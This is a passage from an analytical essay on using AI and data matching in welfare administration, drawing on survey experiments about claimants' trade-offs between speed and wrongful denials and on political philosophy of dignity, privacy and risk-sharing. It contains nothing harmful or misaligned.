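None of the studies changed these conditions one at a time, so they are better evidence that each condition can matter than of how much it matters. The conditions can also conflict. Having to justify changes in writing discouraged counsellors in Poland from changing profiles, but an agency that does not record the reasons for overrides would struggle to find a faulty rule, or to notice that one official changes results only for people with foreign names. One solution is for the people who maintain the software, rather than the official's manager, to read the reasons. A separate auditor could check for discrimination.

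## What claimants and the public say they want

Suppose Mara could have her claim decided by an official in four weeks or by software in three, but the software would wrongly refuse 5 more eligible applicants in every 100. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, put choices like this to 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

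### Faster decisions or more wrongful denials

In two of the three experiments, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). Americans rated 36 combinations of speed and error, in which the AI saved between one and six weeks and made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful denials. The British experiment was about Universal Credit, and some of its 20 combinations had no time saved or no extra errors. In the last experiment, Americans chose between two AI programs 30 times, with no human option.

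If each week saved raises the average rating by $a$ points, and each extra percentage point of wrongful denials lowers it by $b$, then saving a week makes up for $a/b$ percentage points of extra wrongful denials. The table gives this exchange rate for people who answered for themselves, about half of each sample. The weekly figure for the last experiment is converted from the published rate per 1 per cent of the wait.

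| Experiment | Participants | Wait for an official | Extra denials accepted per week saved | Per 1% of the wait saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 987 | 8 weeks | 2.4 points | 0.19 points |
| UK, September 2022 | 1,462 | 4 weeks | 5 points | 0.2 points |
| US, December 2024 | 800 | 40 working days | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |

As a share of the wait, the three rates are almost identical. The British participants look twice as tolerant of errors when the rates are calculated per week because a week was a quarter of their wait but only an eighth of the Americans'. People may have compared the proportions on the screen rather than imagined a week without money, which would be just as hard for Mara at the end of an eight-week wait as at the end of a four-week one. This is only a possible explanation, since the experiments differed in other ways too.

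The British rate implies that the average participant thought a wrongful denial was about as bad as 20 extra weeks of waiting ($1/0.05 = 20$). The first American experiment implies about 42 weeks. Either figure might be reasonable if an appeal soon restores the benefit and backdates it, but both are much too low for someone who gives up and never gets the benefit.

These rates also depend on how participants read the question. If officials wrongly refuse 10 in every 100 eligible people, "5% more" could mean 15 wrongful refusals or 10.5. Dong and colleagues treat the figure as percentage points, which gives 15, but some participants may have thought they were accepting the much smaller increase.

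The rate at which people trade accuracy for speed also does not show that they would accept the AI. When the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, the average British rating was 45.4, slightly on the human side. An AI that saved a week but had an error rate 5 points higher should score about the same, since the two changes cancel out.

### Claimants' views and other people's guesses

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, but only by an average of 5.9 points out of 100 in the first American experiment and 5.7 in Britain. British ratings of the equally good AI had a standard deviation of 28.7 points. If both groups' answers follow a bell curve of that width, a randomly chosen claimant would be less favourable to AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56 per cent of the time. Whether a person receives benefits is therefore a weak predictor of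 which option they would choose.

The other participants had to answer as they thought a member of the opposite group would. In the American experiment, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points. This is about as large as the real gap between the groups, as if non-claimants had assumed that claimants felt as they did. In Britain, Dong and colleagues paid participants 3 pence for each guess within 5 points of the other group's average, but non-claimants still guessed 4.2 points too high. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew claimants, were not noticeably more accurate. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were only 0.9 points too low, which could be chance.

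In the last experiment, claimants gave errors about 9 per cent less weight than non-claimants did, which suggests that concern about suffering from errors does not explain their dislike of AI. They gave speed 51 per cent less weight, so an agency that promotes software by promising quicker decisions may be offering them something they value only about half as much as other people do.

However, the British experiment counted people as claimants only if they were receiving Universal Credit at the time, so someone the department had wrongly refused would have counted as a non-claimant. If the American samples also consisted mainly of people already on benefits, few of the claimants were waiting for a first payment. People who are waiting for one might care much more about speed.

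### Wanting a person, a hearing or an appeal

Mara might prefer an official to software for several reasons. If she expects officials to make fewer mistakes, more accurate software should satisfy her. If she wants to explain why she missed a meeting, she needs to speak to somebody before the decision, but software could still calculate the award. If she wants mistakes corrected, she needs to be able to appeal to someone with the power to correct them. She needs an official to make the original decision only if she objects to being judged by a machine.

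The British participants slightly preferred a human to an equally fast and accurate AI, so speed and accuracy cannot explain their preference unless they doubted the figures. Some may have, since a poll for Nesta, an innovation charity, found that only 40 per cent of the British public trust the public sector to use AI responsibly.

Dong and colleagues also told a randomly chosen group of the British participants that claimants could appeal to public servants against the AI's decision. These participants believed it, but it made no significant difference to their preferences. The confidence interval is consistent with a small effect, though one smaller than the gap between claimants and non-claimants. The Max Planck Society's press release *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) says that the information slightly increased trust but did not make people choose the AI.

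This seems to conflict with the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a national survey of 3,513 people in the UK. 65 per cent said that being able to appeal against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. But they were choosing from a list of safeguards for AI in general, whereas the experiment compared how two groups rated the same benefit system, with and without a mention of appeals. People can want a right of appeal and still prefer an official to a program that makes more mistakes. Participants in the experiment may also have assumed that they could appeal anyway. The experiment is poor evidence that claimants don't care about appeals, but it suggests that an agency cannot win support for an inaccurate system by offering appeals.

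The national survey also asked about AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. In late 2024, 59 per cent of people were concerned about this use and 47 per cent thought it beneficial. Among Black people, 71 per cent were concerned. Overall concern had been 44 per cent two years earlier, though the two samples are not fully comparable. Only 18 per cent of people had heard of such systems, so most were giving a first impression.

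Sixty per cent of respondents worried that officials would rely on the technology instead of their professional judgement, and the same share worried that it would not account for individual circumstances. Just over half saw faster and easier decisions as a benefit. When asked about AI decisions in general, 37 per cent thought that humans should always decide and be able to explain their decisions, while 8 per cent considered accuracy more important than an explanation. But respondents were not told how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. Someone who wants explanations might change their mind if requiring them led to, say, 50 more wrongful denials per 1,000 claims.

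Americans also object more to AI making decisions than to AI assisting with them, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised on matters such as hiring, loans or parole, but 34 per cent would let it assist with hiring and 26 per cent with parole. Around half would not let it have any part in such decisions. The published results do not cover decisions about welfare benefits.

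The closest British equivalent is a poll of 3,000 adults about charities, reported in Civil Society's *Public attitudes split on charities’ AI use, survey finds* (2026). Thirty-eight per cent found it unacceptable for a charity to use AI to decide who gets support, and 33 per cent found it acceptable. Sixty-four per cent accepted its use to detect fraud and scams, though respondents may have been thinking of criminals who target charities. If they would say the same about welfare, they would be most comfortable with fraud detection, the use that led to false accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands.

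### Whether an official makes a process seem fairer

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then showed 223 others one of eight versions of the process. In some versions, the AI decided alone whether to send the owner a warning. In the others, it flagged an address and an official decided. The versions also differed in whether the AI used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether it used public registers or camera footage.

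Participants rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when an official decided. They also rated the decision-maker more competent and more honest, which appeared to explain the difference in fairness. The average benevolence rating was also higher with an official (−0.49) than without one (−1.68), though both were below the midpoint of the scale, which ran from −3 to 3.

Some earlier experiments found no such benefit when a person merely supervised the software. Yurrita and colleagues suggest their result differed because the official judged each flagged case. That is plausible, but they did not compare the two arrangements directly.

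In the interviews, 20 of the 21 people judged the system's integrity by how it reached its decisions, and some objected to being judged by what other people had done. But in the experiment, whether the AI used rules or probabilities did not significantly affect how people rated its integrity. As with appeals, what people said they cared about did not necessarily change their ratings.

A warning letter is much less serious than losing a benefit, and participants judged somebody else's case. They never learned whether the official corrected any mistakes. An official who signed everything would presumably have seemed just as fair if the researchers had described the process the same way. The experiment is good evidence that promising human judgement makes a decision seem fairer, but an agency could exploit that by making the promise without giving officials the time or authority to keep it.

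### Ten people who had been refused food assistance

For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), Jo, Zhang and colleagues interviewed ten Americans who had been refused food assistance at least once. Each tried a chatbot, based on a 2024 language model and an official policy manual, that could explain the rules and refusal letters.

Applicants' preferences depended heavily on their experience of caseworkers. One expected AI to be neutral, after a caseworker had recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars that the applicant said was false. Another, who had no lease to prove housing costs and whose caseworker had suggested a different kind of proof, wanted a human for the interview but thought a language model could collect simple facts such as income and address. A third feared that AI would refuse more people.

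Several applicants liked the idea of getting help without being judged or waiting on the phone for an hour. One liked that with the chatbot "you can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care", but another valued caseworkers because they listened.

Half of the participants accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them. Some talked about it as if it would decide their claims, although it only gave information. Jo and colleagues point out that the participants had no figures on how accurate caseworkers or AI were, so their preferences rested on beliefs about both. The researchers recommend publishing such figures but doubt this would change firmly held beliefs.

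Nine of the ten interviewees had a degree, and the researchers recruited all of them through an online forum, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. They also show why answers to "Would you prefer a human?" are hard to interpret, since one person may imagine a helpful caseworker and another may imagine one who put false information in the file.

### What these preferences can justify

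Participants in these experiments had no income at stake. A claimant with rent due on Friday might accept a faster decision that they would have rejected in a survey, or might be more cautious because a mistake could leave them unable to pay. Dong and colleagues also never offered participants an AI that made fewer mistakes than officials, so their results can't show how many people would still want an official if that meant more wrongful denials.

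Opinions can also change for reasons unrelated to how well a system works. Rutgers reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) describes how political orientation shapes attitudes to AI in Britain too. An agency that redesigned its reviews after every poll would be responding to party politics as much as to claimants' needs.

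Even a stable majority could not justify every trade-off between speed and accuracy. Mara may reasonably risk a wrongful denial to get her decision sooner, but a non-claimant who accepts that risk is accepting it on her behalf. If the law entitles her to 500 a month, other people's willingness to tolerate 5 more errors in 100 is no reason for the agency to withhold it.

Claimants' preferences are a better guide where each option protects their entitlement equally well. Letting claimants choose for themselves is one way to respect those preferences, and it avoids averaging the views of people who want different things. DWP's *Service Modernisation Customer Experience Survey* (2026) covered 10,178 users of nine British services. The most popular idea for modernisation was being able to choose how to contact the department, which 80 per cent favoured. The survey did not cover ordinary Universal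 Credit claims, and choosing between telephone and website is not the same as choosing whether an official or a machine decides. An agency could let applicants make that choice too, provided the wait for an official was short enough for people without savings, but it could hardly let people choose whether to be investigated for fraud.

If everyone must have the same system, the agency has to decide how much weight to give claimants' preferences. Claimants made up 21 per cent of the Americans who answered for themselves, so the overall average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. Counting the two groups equally would move the overall average by about 1.7 points. That would rarely change a decision, so the choice of weights matters less than whether the agency asks claimants what they want.

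There are still good reasons to give claimants' views extra weight. Claimants bear the wrongful denials, and other people misjudge what claimants want even when paid to get it right. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend involving potential claimants in the design of these systems, which makes the systems "human-centred" in the sense of giving people a say. The case for extra weight is strongest for forms, waiting times and hearings, where claimants bear most of the burden. It is weaker for spending on preventing wrongful payments, because taxpayers bear that cost and many of them may need the benefit later. Participants in the three experiments were not asked to weigh wrongful payments against wrongful denials.

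A trial with real claims could answer some of the questions that surveys leave open. An agency could let new applicants choose between an official and software, tell them the waiting time and error rate of each, and randomly vary whether they can speak to an official by telephone before the decision. If most people chose the software when they could speak to an official first, that would suggest they had mainly wanted to be heard. Experienced officials would need to recheck a sample of the decisions, including refusals that nobody appealed against, to make sure the error rates given to applicants were accurate.

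## What kind of society a welfare system should protect

An agency could pay Mara the right amount on time, let her choose between an official and software, and still treat her badly. Suppose her scheme adds 100 a month for parents who live without a partner, and an anonymous caller reports that a man often stays at her flat. An official visits, looks through her wardrobe and bathroom, and questions a neighbour about her visitors. The official has plenty of time and full authority, learns that the man is Mara's brother, who helps look after their father, and correctly leaves her payment unchanged.

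The decision is accurate and a person made it after careful review, so anyone who still objects to the visit needs a view of what a welfare system is for. Marshall, Margalit, Wolff and Anderson each offer one, though none was writing about software.

### Social rights as part of citizenship

In *Citizenship and Social Class and other essays* (1950), the British sociologist T. H. Marshall divided citizenship into civil, political and social rights. Civil rights protect individual freedom, and political rights give people a share in power. Social rights guarantee people at least a little economic security and, at their fullest, a civilised life by the standards of their society.

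Marshall contrasted this with the English Poor Law after 1834. People who accepted relief lost their liberty in practice by entering a workhouse, and until 1918 they lost any right to vote. He therefore described poor relief as an alternative to citizenship rather than part of it.

Marshall thought that social services reduced insecurity and narrowed the gaps between the healthy and the sick, the employed and the unemployed, and the old and the active. He did not think their main purpose was to make incomes equal. Sickness, unemployment and old age are social risks, meaning misfortunes against which a welfare state protects people. For Marshall, "equality of status is more important than equality of income", and equal status came partly from routines that everyone shared, such as having an insurance card stamped or collecting a children's allowance from the post office.

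A means-tested benefit can narrow the gap in incomes but also mark out the people who receive it. Marshall saw this danger in the legal aid scheme of his day, in which officers of the National Assistance Board were going to assess applicants' means. The Board also ran means-tested relief, and he wondered whether this link with the old Poor Law would deter people who were entitled to help. Mara's benefit carries the same danger whether an official or a computer checks her wages. Austria's family allowance largely avoids it because rich and poor families both receive the money, even if they no longer queue for it.

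Marshall also accepted that some social rights cannot be exact legal claims. A state can easily guarantee every child a school place, but not good teaching. When a city clears its slums, one family may get a new home before another in worse conditions because the first family's district comes earlier in the plan. Officials need discretion over services like these, and over any help with caring for Mara's father. They need much less discretion over her 500 a month, which a court can enforce.

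### Humiliation and shameful questions

In *The Decent Society* (1996), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. He defines humiliation as anything that gives a person a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured, so feelings alone don't determine whether someone has been humiliated. A landlord may resent having to declare his rents without having a sound reason to feel humiliated, while someone used to contempt may have a very good reason and feel nothing.

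The standard applies to clerks as well as to police officers and judges, and *Trust in the Decent Society*, from the Vienna research institute IWM, adds that distrust is itself humiliating. Mara has little reason to take a check that every claimant goes through personally, but if the agency searches her bathroom because of a rumour, she can see that it believes a stranger over her. According to Paul Nicholson's review in *The Month*, Margalit prefers welfare to charity in principle, but wants the state to administer it with great care and is wary of bureaucracy even where it is necessary.

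In *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, the political theorist Steven Lukes considered Margalit's account of humiliation a challenging way to bring many kinds of maltreatment under one concept, but found four difficulties in it. For a welfare agency, an obvious difficulty is deciding what counts as a sound reason. A manager who thinks a home visit is routine and a claimant who thinks it is degrading could both accept Margalit's definition.

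In *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, Jonathan Wolff (1998) argued that a policy can be fair and still disrespectful to the people it helps. Many egalitarians believe that justice requires the state to compensate people for bad luck but not for their own choices, a view known as luck egalitarianism. To apply it, the state has to find out whether luck or choice caused a person's situation. Someone who is out of work when jobs are plentiful would have to show that they had tried hard and that nobody wanted them, and Wolff argued that having to reveal this damages a person's self-respect.

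*What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?* replies that this would not happen in an ideal egalitarian society. People there would not judge anyone's worth by their earning power, so they would have no reason to be ashamed of lacking marketable talent. This may well be right, but it doesn't help an agency whose claimants live in a society where jobs and wages affect how people see each other. The reply does show that shame depends on what people believe about a fact. Mara probably won't mind giving her bank account number, but she might mind explaining why three employers turned her down.

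Avoiding shameful questions costs money. Suppose 1,000 unemployed people receive 500 a month, and 100 of them are not really looking for work. Interviewing everyone about their failures would identify all 100, but it would also subject the other 900 to the same questions. Without the interviews, the agency spends 50,000 a month on people who don't meet the conditions, or about 56 a month for each of the 900 it spares. Someone who agreed with Wolff might accept a cost of 56 per person but not 500.

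### Standing as an equal

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) attacks luck egalitarianism more broadly. She imagines a "State Equality Board" that sends a letter with each payment. The board tells people with few talents that their abilities are worth little to anyone, so more productive citizens will share what they have made. Anderson argues that any self-respecting citizen would be insulted by this letter.

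Anderson argues that the insult would remain even if the board stopped sending the letters and made its enquiries in secret, because the reason for the payment would still be that the recipient is inferior. She distinguishes compassion, which is a response to suffering, from pity, which involves comparing the sufferer with oneself and looking down on them.

In her alternative, which she calls democratic equality, citizens help each other because they are equals. Nobody should have to live at another person's mercy or grovel for their share. The state guarantees effective access, throughout life, to whatever people need to escape oppression and take part in society. This includes food, medical care, education and the ability to appear in public without shame. It also includes private space, since many relationships cannot survive other people's scrutiny. The official in Mara's bathroom is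 intruding on private space that the welfare system is supposed to protect.

Anderson would let a state make an income depend on work if the person is able to work, can find a job and has no conflicting duties, and somebody has to check those facts. But Anderson rejects judging how responsibly people have used their opportunities. Under luck egalitarian rules, officials deciding whether to treat a former soldier's lung cancer would have to ask if he should have resisted the cigarettes that calmed him in combat. She would treat him regardless, so nobody would have to ask, and would tax cigarettes to cover the cost.

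Her argument also changes how the agency should regard Mara's care for her father. Carers do work that other people would otherwise have to do or pay for, so Anderson thinks society must not leave them dependent on someone else's goodwill. The agency would still need to know roughly how many hours of care Mara provides, but it would not need her to apologise for working part-time.

### The visit and the silent match

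The agency could replace the home visit with software that compares addresses on bank accounts, car registrations and tax records every night. No official would open Mara's wardrobe, the neighbour would hear nothing, and she would avoid an awkward conversation. This would be a clear improvement if shame were the only concern.

But the agency used to visit only people whom somebody had reported. That might have been 50 households in 10,000. The agency now examines all 10,000, along with anyone who shares an address with them. Mara's brother, who has never claimed anything, may appear in the results because he registered his car at her flat. Nobody has humiliated him, and he may never find out that the agency examined him.

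None of the four writers drew up rules for a benefits office, so the table contains inferences from their arguments.

| Writer | Checks | Data collection | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | Treat claimants like other citizens | Ask for facts that establish a right | Little over cash, more over services |
| Margalit | Give honest people no sound reason to feel degraded | Protect facts whose exposure would degrade someone | Never use it to put claimants in their place |
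| Wolff | Tolerate some wrongful payments to avoid shaming people | Prefer facts that people don't mind revealing | Don't make help depend on confessing failure to an official |
| Anderson | Check conditions such as income, not character | Leave claimants a private life | Nobody's livelihood should depend on an official's goodwill |

The home visit does badly in every row, although a human carried it out. The silent match does well by Wolff's standard, because Mara does not have to confess anything, but it is doubtful by Anderson's. Anderson was writing about secrecy over the reasons for giving aid, not about surveillance, but her argument extends naturally to a state that watches only its poorer citizens and keeps quiet about it to avoid offending them.

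A less intrusive agency could ask Mara to declare whether she lives with a partner, search other records only if it had specific evidence that her declaration was false, and tell her afterwards what it had looked at. It would catch fewer false declarations. Alternatively, parliament could stop asking about partners and pay every parent the same amount. If 6,000 of 10,000 parents now receive the extra 100 a month, the same budget would give every parent 60. Nobody would have to account for overnight guests, but lone parents, who are probably poorer on average, would each lose 40. Protecting privacy can therefore conflict with helping those who most need it, even when everyone means well.

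### How information can divide a shared risk

The political scientists Torben Iversen and Philipp Rehm argue in *Big Data and the Welfare State* (2022) that data about people can also weaken the willingness to share social risks. While they were writing the book, one of them unexpectedly fell seriously ill. The treatment cost more than 250,000 dollars, but if the insurer had spread the bill evenly over its policyholders, each would have paid less than a cent.

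Suppose two groups of equal size face a loss of 10,000. People in one group have a 2 per cent chance of suffering it, and people in the other have a 10 per cent chance. Ignoring administrative costs, a common premium that covers the losses is

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{0.02 + 0.10}{2} = 600$$

With separate premiums, the low-risk group would pay 200 and the high-risk group 1,000. Each low-risk person gains 400 by leaving the common pool. If half of them leave, the premium for those who remain rises to about 733, which gives the other half an even stronger reason to leave. Once they have all left, the high-risk group pays the full 1,000. Total losses are the same, but the low-risk group no longer helps cover the losses of the high-risk group.

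If nobody knows which group they belong to, everyone faces the same 6 per cent chance as far as anyone can tell, and 600 is a fair price for all. An insurer that can't tell the groups apart can't offer the low-risk group a premium of 200, because high-risk people would buy the policy too. Better data let insurers distinguish the groups and charge them different premiums. Car insurers already use devices that record speed and braking, and the American company John Hancock sells life insurance whose price depends partly on data from an activity tracker. A careless driver can respond to a higher premium by slowing down, but someone with an inherited illness can't do anything comparable.

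*An Introduction to Big Data and the Welfare State* (Iversen and Rehm, 2022) describes three effects that reinforce each other. Better information makes people more aware of their own risks, which divides opinion about public insurance. It also makes private insurance more feasible, and the private option divides opinion further.

### Whether the state can forbid the sorting

The state can make everybody join. Public insurance usually does this, and it charges people according to their income rather than their risk. It could do so even with perfect information about who is likely to fall ill.

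Compulsion also makes private insurance less attractive. A low-risk person who must pay 600 to the public scheme and then buys a private policy for 200 pays 800 in all. Iversen and Rehm call this the double-payment problem. It can even lead wealthy people to demand better public services, since they are paying for them anyway. But a government can undo it by giving a refund to people who opt out. If the private policy is just as good and the refund is $r$, opting out is cheaper when

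$$600 - r + 200 < 600$$

A refund of anything over 200 would therefore be enough.

A compulsory scheme also needs voters' support. If the low-risk group made up 60 per cent of the population, the common premium would be 520, and a majority could save 320 each by abolishing the scheme. They might still support it out of solidarity, or because they feared that they or their children would end up in the high-risk group. Iversen and Rehm expect better information to weaken this fear.

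Their evidence is mostly indirect, because insurers keep their data and algorithms private. In Sweden, unions, which are largely separated by occupation, run the unemployment insurance funds. When more of the cost shifted to the individual funds, the differences between members' contributions grew dramatically, until legislation reduced them. Sorting can therefore happen without private companies, but a parliament can reverse it. In Denmark, which has about 5.8 million people, employers provide private health insurance to almost 2.2 million employees. Since this supplements a public system that remains popular, it is weaker evidence that solidarity is collapsing.

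Private competition is less of a threat to a benefit like Mara's. Poverty often lasts, so insuring against it requires continuing payments from people who aren't poor, and Iversen and Rehm point out that private insurers cannot organise these. The danger to Mara's benefit is political, because people who can see that they will probably never need it may vote to cut it. Such cuts are not inevitable. Medicaid, for example, has broad support among Americans who aren't poor, some of whom may need it for long-term care.

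### Alston's warning

Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, brought many of these concerns together in *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), a report to the General Assembly. He drew on visits to the United States and Britain and on about 60 submissions from governments, organisations and individuals.

Alston argued that governments present digital welfare as neutral modernisation, though it often arrives with budget cuts, narrower eligibility and harsher sanctions. It can also reverse accountability. In Marshall's account, the state must honour citizens' rights, but digital applicants have to keep proving, often online, that they deserve help. Governments also learn more about citizens without becoming more transparent themselves.

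The worst outcome would be a "digital welfare dystopia", in which governments use unrestricted data matching to punish the smallest irregularity in a claimant's record but avoid doing the same to the well-off. Alston acknowledged that close surveillance of the poor is much older than computers. Digital surveillance differs partly in how long it preserves details. An official who noticed a small inconsistency in Mara's file in 2019 has probably forgotten it, but a database can keep it indefinitely and a new program can find it.

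Technology does not necessarily spare people shame either. Claimants in several countries received payment cards that shopkeepers could recognise as welfare cards, and some felt embarrassed to use them. The cards also let authorities and companies monitor what people bought. Making the cards look ordinary would prevent the embarrassment but not the monitoring.

Alston thought that digital welfare could greatly improve poor people's lives. The report recommends offering a genuine alternative to people who can't or won't use digital services, and involving claimants in designing the systems. It also urges governments to ask first how technology could raise living standards, rather than how it could catch fraud.

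Alston anticipated the complaint that the report is one-sided, and answered that digital welfare already has many advocates. That is a fair reason for writing a warning, but the one-sidedness limits the report's value as evidence. Submissions about problems can show what goes wrong in many countries, but not how often. Alston's view that governments frequently overstate fraud is likewise based on country visits and selected cases, not on a systematic comparison of estimates.

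### The case for accuracy, fraud control and low cost

Defenders of data matching can appeal to fairness. Someone who hides a partner's income takes money from a scheme funded by other people, many of whom are not rich. Anderson's democratic equality also relies on reciprocity, since most people who can work get their income by contributing. India's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2018, when it upheld Aadhaar, an identity system that uses fingerprints and iris scans and covers more than 1.2 billion people. The court considered ensuring that benefits reach the intended people a legitimate aim and the loss of privacy minimal.

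Savings can also help claimants. If matching saves 5 million a year in a scheme with 40,000 claimants, parliament could raise each award by 125 a year, or about 10 a month. Some claimants would happily accept a nightly comparison of addresses for that. Money saved by no longer processing wages by hand could also pay for benefits, or for caseworkers who help people with complicated lives. But parliament might use the savings for a tax cut instead, and Alston's observation about budget cuts is a reason not to assume that claimants will benefit.

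The political argument is more ambitious. Voters who believe that cheating is common may refuse to fund the system, and a large cut would harm Mara more than any database search. On this view, accuracy and fraud control not only save money but also protect the solidarity that a generous welfare state depends on, especially when better information already gives low-risk people a reason to leave the system.

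This is plausible, but the opposite could also happen. A minister who announces a crackdown every few months may convince voters that fraud is everywhere. Alston recalls Ronald Reagan's "welfare queen", a stereotype of the undeserving claimant that conservative politicians used to discredit social protection itself. Wrongful accusations can also destroy trust, as the Dutch government discovered. And an agency that looks only for overpayments can't claim to be aiming for accuracy, because it would then search just as hard for underpayments, such as the carer's supplement that Mara never received.

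### What evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about facts. An agency can estimate fraud by thoroughly checking a random sample of claims and separating deliberate deception from honest mistakes. Researchers could test the political argument by randomly assigning voters to hear about a crackdown, the measured fraud rate, or nothing, then asking how much they would spend on benefits. Interviews could show whether claimants who learn about silent matching feel relieved or spied on. Research by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, which Alston cites, found that civil society groups were more concerned about stigma and feeling targeted than about privacy itself.

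Other disagreements would remain even if the evidence were perfect. If nightly matching saved exactly 5 million, never made a mistake and was never noticed by any claimant, someone who cared only about correct payments and people's feelings would have no objection. But a person who agreed with Anderson could still object that the state was treating claimants as suspects while treating other citizens as equals.

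People disagree about the insurance example in the same way, since nobody disputes the arithmetic. One person thinks the low-risk group is entitled to keep the 400 because it reflects their lower risk. Another thinks good health is mostly luck, and that citizens owe each other protection against bad luck. Anderson would reject the first view and the reasoning behind the second. She would require the contribution because citizens must secure the conditions of each other's freedom, whether or not anyone deserved their misfortune.

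Disagreements about values are easily mistaken for disagreements about facts. When Alston calls the focus on fraud disproportionate, for example, a government may respond with a higher estimate of fraud. But the amount of fraud alone doesn't determine whether an official should search a bathroom to protect 100 a month, or whether the agency should check at all.

One way to separate the two is to imagine the same check on better-off people. Suppose the tax authority offers homeowners who live alone a tax relief worth 100 a month. If ministers would not let it compare homeowners' addresses every night, they should have to explain why they treat Mara differently. They might have evidence, which auditors could examine, that false claims are much more common in her scheme. If their reason is that homeowners would never put up with it, they have admitted that Mara's privacy counts for less.
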